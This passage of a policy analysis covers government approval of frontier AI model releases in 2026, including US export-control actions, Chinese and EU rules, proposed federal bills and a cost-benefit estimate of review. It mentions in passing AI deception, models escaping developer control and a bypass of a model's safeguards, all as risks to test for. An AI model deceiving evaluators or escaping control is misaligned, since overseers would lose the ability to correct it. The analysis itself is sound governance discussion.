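Critics say that companies now need the government's permission in practice, regardless of the order's wording. Adam Conner, who also wrote the October article on the framework, makes this argument most fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later, when it could see what might happen if it refused.

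Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that a president can decide in secret which models the public gets and who gets them early, and could use that power to favor a political ally or a business partner. The worry has some basis, because the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March after the company sought limits on the use of its models. Rasser doesn't rely on a claim of retaliation and thinks that even a justified order needed a proper process. Without one, in Rasser's view, the government took one company's word over another's.

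The administration says that it had a real security concern and that companies decide for themselves when to release a model. The official who denied giving GPT-5.6 a green light said that the executive order bars mandatory licensing. The order says only that its section on frontier models does not authorize licensing, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic therefore didn't violate the order, contrary to what some critics imply, but the order doesn't protect companies from another such letter. The administration has also been inconsistent about who decides. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

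It is uncertain whether the Commerce Department had the power to do this. The department relied on a 2018 export law and on rules that treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. But when a foreigner types a question to a model on an American server, the model never leaves the country. Rasser cites a *Harvard Law Review* analysis that makes this point and a lawsuit that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, filed on 23 June. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of export controls of its kind, so no precedent settled the question. The controls ended after 18 days, which left little time for a court to rule on them.

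One way to classify the system is by what happens if the government does nothing. Fable 5 was already on sale when the government removed it, so that case is closer to a recall. Only about 20 companies had GPT-5.6 until officials finished their tests, so for two weeks the arrangement worked like pre-market approval, though there were no published requirements for what evidence a company had to provide.

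### How much restraint there has been

The table separates delays that the government caused from those that companies chose.

| Model | Government delay | Company's own delay | Known changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 18 days, after 3 days on sale | None known | New classifier against the reported bypass |
| GPT-5.6 | 13 days | None known | "Many changes", not described |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Several weeks for parts of the work | More refusals, tighter security, more monitoring |
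| Claude Fable 5.2 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Unknown | Unknown | Stronger refusals after private testing |

The 13-day figure for GPT-5.6 measures the delay unusually well, because Altman said at the time that OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June. Boeing waited years for the MAX 10, but AI models go out of date much faster than aircraft. GPT-6 Astra arrived 69 days after the planned launch, so the delay took up almost a fifth of GPT-5.6's time as OpenAI's newest model.

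There is no sign that releases have become less frequent overall. The next table compares the timing of OpenAI's releases since June with two gaps between releases in 2025. It dates GPT-5.6 from its general release.

| OpenAI releases | Days between them |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (7 August 2025) to GPT-5.1 (12 November 2025) | 97 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 (11 December 2025) | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 (9 July 2026) to GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) | 56 |
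| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November 2026) | 75 |

Both of the recent gaps between releases fall between the two earlier ones in length. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 in 153 days, or about 77 days per release. But version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has improved, so these figures could hide either a slowdown or an acceleration in progress.

The June order may also have done little to restrain the race because it applied to only one company, whereas the regulator in the two-firm example treats both firms alike. Anthropic's strongest models were unavailable for two weeks in June, while its competitors could keep selling theirs. When OpenAI finally released GPT-5.6, Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models the same week.

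Five months and a handful of models are too little evidence to tell whether the government would ever refuse a model outright. It let Fable 5 return and let GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra go ahead, but a reviewer who would turn down 30% of models would still pass three in a row about a third of the time. The cases also come from only two companies, both of which had worked with government testers for years. They provide almost no evidence about harm, since nobody knows what attackers would have done with Fable 5 in those 18 days or with an unmodified GPT-5.6.

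The largest effect of review could be that companies fix problems before showing a model to officials, which outsiders can't see. A drug company may similarly drop a product before applying for approval. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before its launch, when it was also helping the government develop its approach. The company might well have done so anyway, given how dangerous it believed the model was.

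### China and the European Union

China comes closer to requiring approval. Since 15 August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and file their model with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. This is legally a filing, but in practice companies wait for the regulator to accept it. Under a 2024 technical standard, they should test a model with at least 2,000 questions. In samples from the tests, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable, and it must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer.

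Companies therefore know what standard they have to meet, unlike American developers, who face a classified benchmark. But the tests mostly cover political content, discrimination and other unacceptable answers, so a model that is very good at hacking could still pass. The rules also exempt models that a company uses only internally.

The Chinese requirement has probably delayed some launches. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 but did not open it to the whole public until 31 August, after regulators cleared it. Part of the delay was because there were no final rules before the summer, much as Joby and Archer had to wait for the FAA to decide how to classify their air taxis. The requirement hasn't ended competition, since Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are still developing frontier models.

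The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers without making them wait for approval. The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who breach these duties up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order a company to withdraw a model.

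As Constantin points out, the Commission can evaluate a model itself only once the model is on the market. Europe's system therefore resembles the self-certification of American cars. It does more than the 1966 law to make companies look for dangers that nobody has written a test for, because they must assess each model's risks themselves. But if a developer gets that assessment wrong, European customers may be using the model before any regulator has examined it.

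## Which approval schemes are proposed for frontier AI, and who opposes them

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a law that makes developers wait for approval. No US federal law even requires anyone to evaluate a model's risks before release, according to the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal the advocacy group Future of Life Institute published on 4 December 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by July the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all favored outside testing before release and a body that could limit access to dangerous models. The proposals differ mainly in who has to prove what.

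Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, compares AI to drugs. PulseAugur's *AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton calls for drug-like regulation*, a machine-written summary of an interview, reports that he wants independent testing and review of AI applications. If AI were regulated exactly as drugs are, a government agency could keep a model off the market until its developer showed that the benefits outweighed the risks. The rules might also cover internal deployment, as drug law covers human trials. But the comparison doesn't settle which models need review or how long review should take.

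### A standards body paid for by the industry

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a more specific plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July 2026. It proposes a body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organization that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The new body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were public.

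Developers would submit these models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and signs of deception. The body would update them perhaps every quarter and eventually write some in secret, so that developers couldn't train models to pass them.

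Hassabis's plan would become an approval gate once review moved from voluntary to compulsory, and that move is the plan's weak point. He gives no date for it and doesn't say who would judge whether the tests work. Some of the companies funding the body might also prefer that the move never happened.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding to the way credit-rating agencies were funded before the 2008 financial crisis, when they took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. FINRA tries to limit this problem by giving its public governors a majority over industry representatives. The council's experts would go further and bar AI companies' money from funding the writing of safety standards, while allowing it to pay for shared testing equipment.

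Hassabis hoped to have the body operating before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In July the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reports that even David Sacks, who has generally opposed anything resembling licensing, thought it better than direct government regulation.

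### Anthropic's framework and its leaked bill

In a June essay, Amodei argued that the government should regulate frontier models much as the FAA regulates aircraft, blocking or reversing a release that fails high safety standards. Anthropic's accompanying framework (2026) would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, and hire an independent evaluator to review their conclusions.

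The framework lists several ways to stop a dangerous model. One would let an agency bar a company from deploying further models if it had skipped a required evaluation or given the evaluator too little time or access. This resembles pre-market approval because missing evidence would be enough to block deployment.

The bill that Anthropic then circulated in Congress appears to be much weaker. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only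 if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to block a model, and that no other agency could suspend its development, deployment or internal use.

The draft reverses the burden of proof that makes approval powerful. Under rules like these, Frances Kelsey would have had to prove to a judge that thalidomide posed an imminent danger. Even before a model's release, the regulator would be in roughly the position the FDA was in after Vioxx went on sale.

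Anthropic says the bill represents its June framework, which offered court enforcement as one option. But the framework also suggested licensing evaluators and assigning them at random so that companies couldn't shop for a lenient one. Under the draft bill, evaluators only register with the Commerce Department, and the company they examine may pay them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

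By 20 October Anthropic had promised to rewrite the part of the leaked bill that overrides some state laws, but this would not change the grounds for blocking a model. In another essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for five kinds of regulation and said that Anthropic had voluntarily adopted some of them. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfriendly response outside the company. Amodei's separate idea of a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build its successor would restrain internal deployment more directly than the leaked bill.

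### The proposals for compulsory federal review

Critics of Anthropic's draft usually compare it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The act would let the Commerce Department suspend a model's development or deployment after making a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", according to CFO Dive. The department wouldn't have to go to court first. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that developers would have 72 hours to report serious incidents, and that government auditors would check every year whether the firms evaluating AI companies were still independent of them. The act gives the government a stronger emergency power to stop a model than Anthropic's draft does, but a model could still go on sale unless officials acted.

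On 18 September Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. It would require developers of the most powerful models to give the National Security Agency (NSA) full access before release. The NSA would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, describes a duty to submit to review but no power for the NSA to refuse a model. Without that power, the bill would require testing before release but not approval.

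*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) names no author but appears to be the framework that Democrats put forward in November. It proposes hazard levels for AI like those for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs, with safeguards for each level. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies and check the safeguards while a model was in development. They would see dangers in internal use that a review at release would miss, but the framework doesn't explicitly let them stop a release.

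| | Hassabis's standards body | Anthropic's leaked bill | American AI Security Act | Democratic framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department petitions | The NSA tests; who decides on release is unclear | Agencies set hazard levels; federal examiners check companies |
| What triggers review | High scores on the body's benchmarks | Periodic evaluations of large developers | Planned release of one of the most powerful models | Development of the most advanced models |
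| What must be shown | That the model passes the body's tests | By the government: an imminent risk above the damage or casualty threshold | No known pass mark; the developer must give full access | That safeguards match the model's hazard level |
| How long it takes | Up to 30 days | No known limit; evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours | Unclear | Continuous |
| Can release be blocked? | Only once the tests become compulsory | Yes, in narrow cases | Unclear | No explicit power |
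| Is internal deployment covered? | Not addressed | Partly, since a court could block a model's use | Review is tied to release | Yes, through examiners during development |

Some groups want stricter requirements than any of these proposals. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy organizations asked for binding standards written by the government, and for models to be examined before both internal and external deployment. The Future of Life Institute's proposal would require independent testing before companies use or deploy these systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

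None of these schemes is likely to become law soon. Semafor reported that a bill planned by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that members of the new Congress are keen to regulate AI, but that President Trump could veto what they pass. The administration still says it prefers a light touch, despite its interventions in June.

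### What the state laws do instead

California, New York and Illinois already regulate frontier developers, but none requires pre-market approval. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the three states' laws share a core requirement that developers write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must report serious incidents, and a violation of the law can cost up to $1 million. An analysis by the California State Assembly calls the law "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies less time to report an incident. Illinois's law, passed in July 2026, also requires audits by outside firms, making it the most demanding of the three.

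These laws make a company's promises legally binding, so it can't quietly drop a safeguard when a rival gets ahead in the race. But each company chooses its own safeguards, so a careless developer can comply by committing to very few. The $1 million penalty is also far too small to deter a company that earns billions.

In *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, Hashim expects states to consider accrediting auditors, setting safety standards and requiring outside evaluations next. That prospect is one reason companies want a federal law that overrides state laws, and it is also why some supporters of regulation oppose particular federal bills. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode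 too many state laws.

### The complaint that nobody knows what approval requires

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, argued that the June executive order had created compulsory licensing that was voluntary only in name. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he objected that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a license, and that even the administration didn't seem to know which safety standards would make it comfortable with the wide release of a model as capable as Mythos.

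Ball is describing an improvised system, and a law could address the complaint about secrecy by making its requirements public. Hassabis's proposed body would set tests to pass, and the Democratic framework would require hazard levels to be published within six months. Publication wouldn't solve the scientific problem, because a published test can still be a bad one, as Britain's cabin-strength standard was for the Comet. The Council on Foreign Relations' experts think there is still no settled way to assess frontier models.

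Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of individual models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). The companies would be selected by a measure such as annual spending on AI research. A regulator could then look at how a company handles security, testing and internal use across all its work, without deciding whether each update is a new model. This suits AI better than a drug-style review, partly because models change constantly and some of the danger arises before release.

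But supervising a company doesn't stop it from releasing a particular model, and some banks have taken disastrous risks under supervision. A spending threshold would also miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. Anthropic's framework partly combines the two approaches by using both training computation and company size to decide who is covered. Company-wide supervision with a veto over a few specific steps, such as publishing weights, would probably fit frontier AI better than either approach alone.

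### Delay and the advantage to large firms

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that approval for AI would spread the harms of slow drug approval across the whole economy. A delayed drug affects people with one disease, while a delayed general-purpose model affects everyone who would have used it, including people defending computer systems. Sacks has mocked Amodei's approach as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licenses. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

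A better reply is that the proposed reviews are short. If every model waits 30 days, customers get each one a month later, but new models can arrive as often as before because the company works on the next one during the review. But deadlines slip when a regulator has too few staff, and experts at the Council on Foreign Relations think people able to test frontier models are the scarcest resource. A short deadline could also lead to the kind of rushed approval that critics of the FDA's deadlines complain about.

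The other economic objection is that the largest developers support review because they can afford it. The suspicion is reasonable, since approval has made it harder for small device companies to operate. Supporters reply that their thresholds exempt small firms. For instance, a $20 million review would take 2% of a large company's $1 billion research budget, while a start-up with a $50 million budget would be exempt and pay nothing.

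If the cost of training a dangerous model falls, an exemption for small firms could let them build one without review. Anthropic's framework suggests moving to a threshold based on what a model can do, and Hassabis would use one from the start. But under that threshold, a small company that builds an unusually capable model has to pay for review just as it begins to compete with the leading ones. Publicly funding its tests would be fairer than exempting it.

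### Political abuse and foreign rivals

The Cato Institute (2026) argues that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies the government dislikes, and that the danger is greater because people use AI to produce speech. This argument is hard to dismiss because the government acted against Anthropic in June, three months after the Pentagon blacklisted the company.

Supporters can answer that officials have already intervened without an approval law, so the realistic alternative to one is unwritten discretion. Anthropic's framework would hold equally capable models to the same standard, let an agency act only on listed violations and give developers a fast appeal to the courts. The Democratic framework would keep examiners out of content moderation and business decisions. These protections are useful, but each also makes it harder to stop a dangerous model that nobody foresaw. The leaked bill,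 for example, restricts the veto so heavily to prevent misuse that the government could seldom use it.

Opponents also fear that American companies will wait for approval while foreign competitors release similar models, some with weights that anyone can download. Hassabis would apply the same tests to foreign and open-weight models, and Gottheimer has proposed a separate bill to keep Chinese open-weight models off federal government systems. Either rule could keep such models out of many American businesses and offices, but criminals could still download the open-weight ones.

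How much an approval delay matters depends on the size of the lead. A 30-day wait before release doesn't let a rival six months behind catch up, particularly if the American company can keep using the model for research. Controls on internal deployment would reduce the lead more, but they are the ones that would address dangers before release. Supporters of approval therefore face a trade-off between addressing those dangers and preserving the lead. An international agreement could ease it, but American law can't remove it.

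### Where the two sides disagree

The disagreement depends on the cost of delay, the cost and likelihood of a disaster, and how often tests would prevent one. For a rough calculation, suppose a new model is worth $5 billion a month more to its users than the one it replaces, review delays it by a month, and a dangerous model might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. Review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than 0.5 percentage points (5 ÷ 1,000). If the tests catch only one dangerous model in four, the chance of disaster without review has to be above 2% for review to be worthwhile.

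If the disaster would cost $100 trillion, the 2% needed to justify a month's delay falls to 0.02%. If it would cost $1 billion, the damage threshold in Anthropic's draft, no review could justify that delay. Signers of the September letter, which calls the risks "plausibly existential", will therefore accept costs that look absurd to someone who expects ordinary cybercrime.

If tests caught three dangerous models in four, the required chance of disaster would fall from 2% to about 0.7%. Ball's criticism and the doubts of the Council on Foreign Relations' experts are reasons to set the required chance higher.

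If officials held back one safe model in ten for an extra six months for political reasons, that would add an average of $3 billion to the cost of each review and raise the required chance from 2% to 3.2%.

**The cost of delay.** If review runs alongside the company's own tests and adds only three days, the required chance falls to 0.2%.

The figures are invented, but they suggest that people disagree most about how severe the risk is. Plausible estimates of delay differ by perhaps a factor of ten, while estimates of the worst disaster differ by a factor of thousands. Delay is also the easiest of the four to measure. A trial period like the one Hassabis proposes could show how long reviews take and whether they catch common kinds of misbehavior, but it could show much less about the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.
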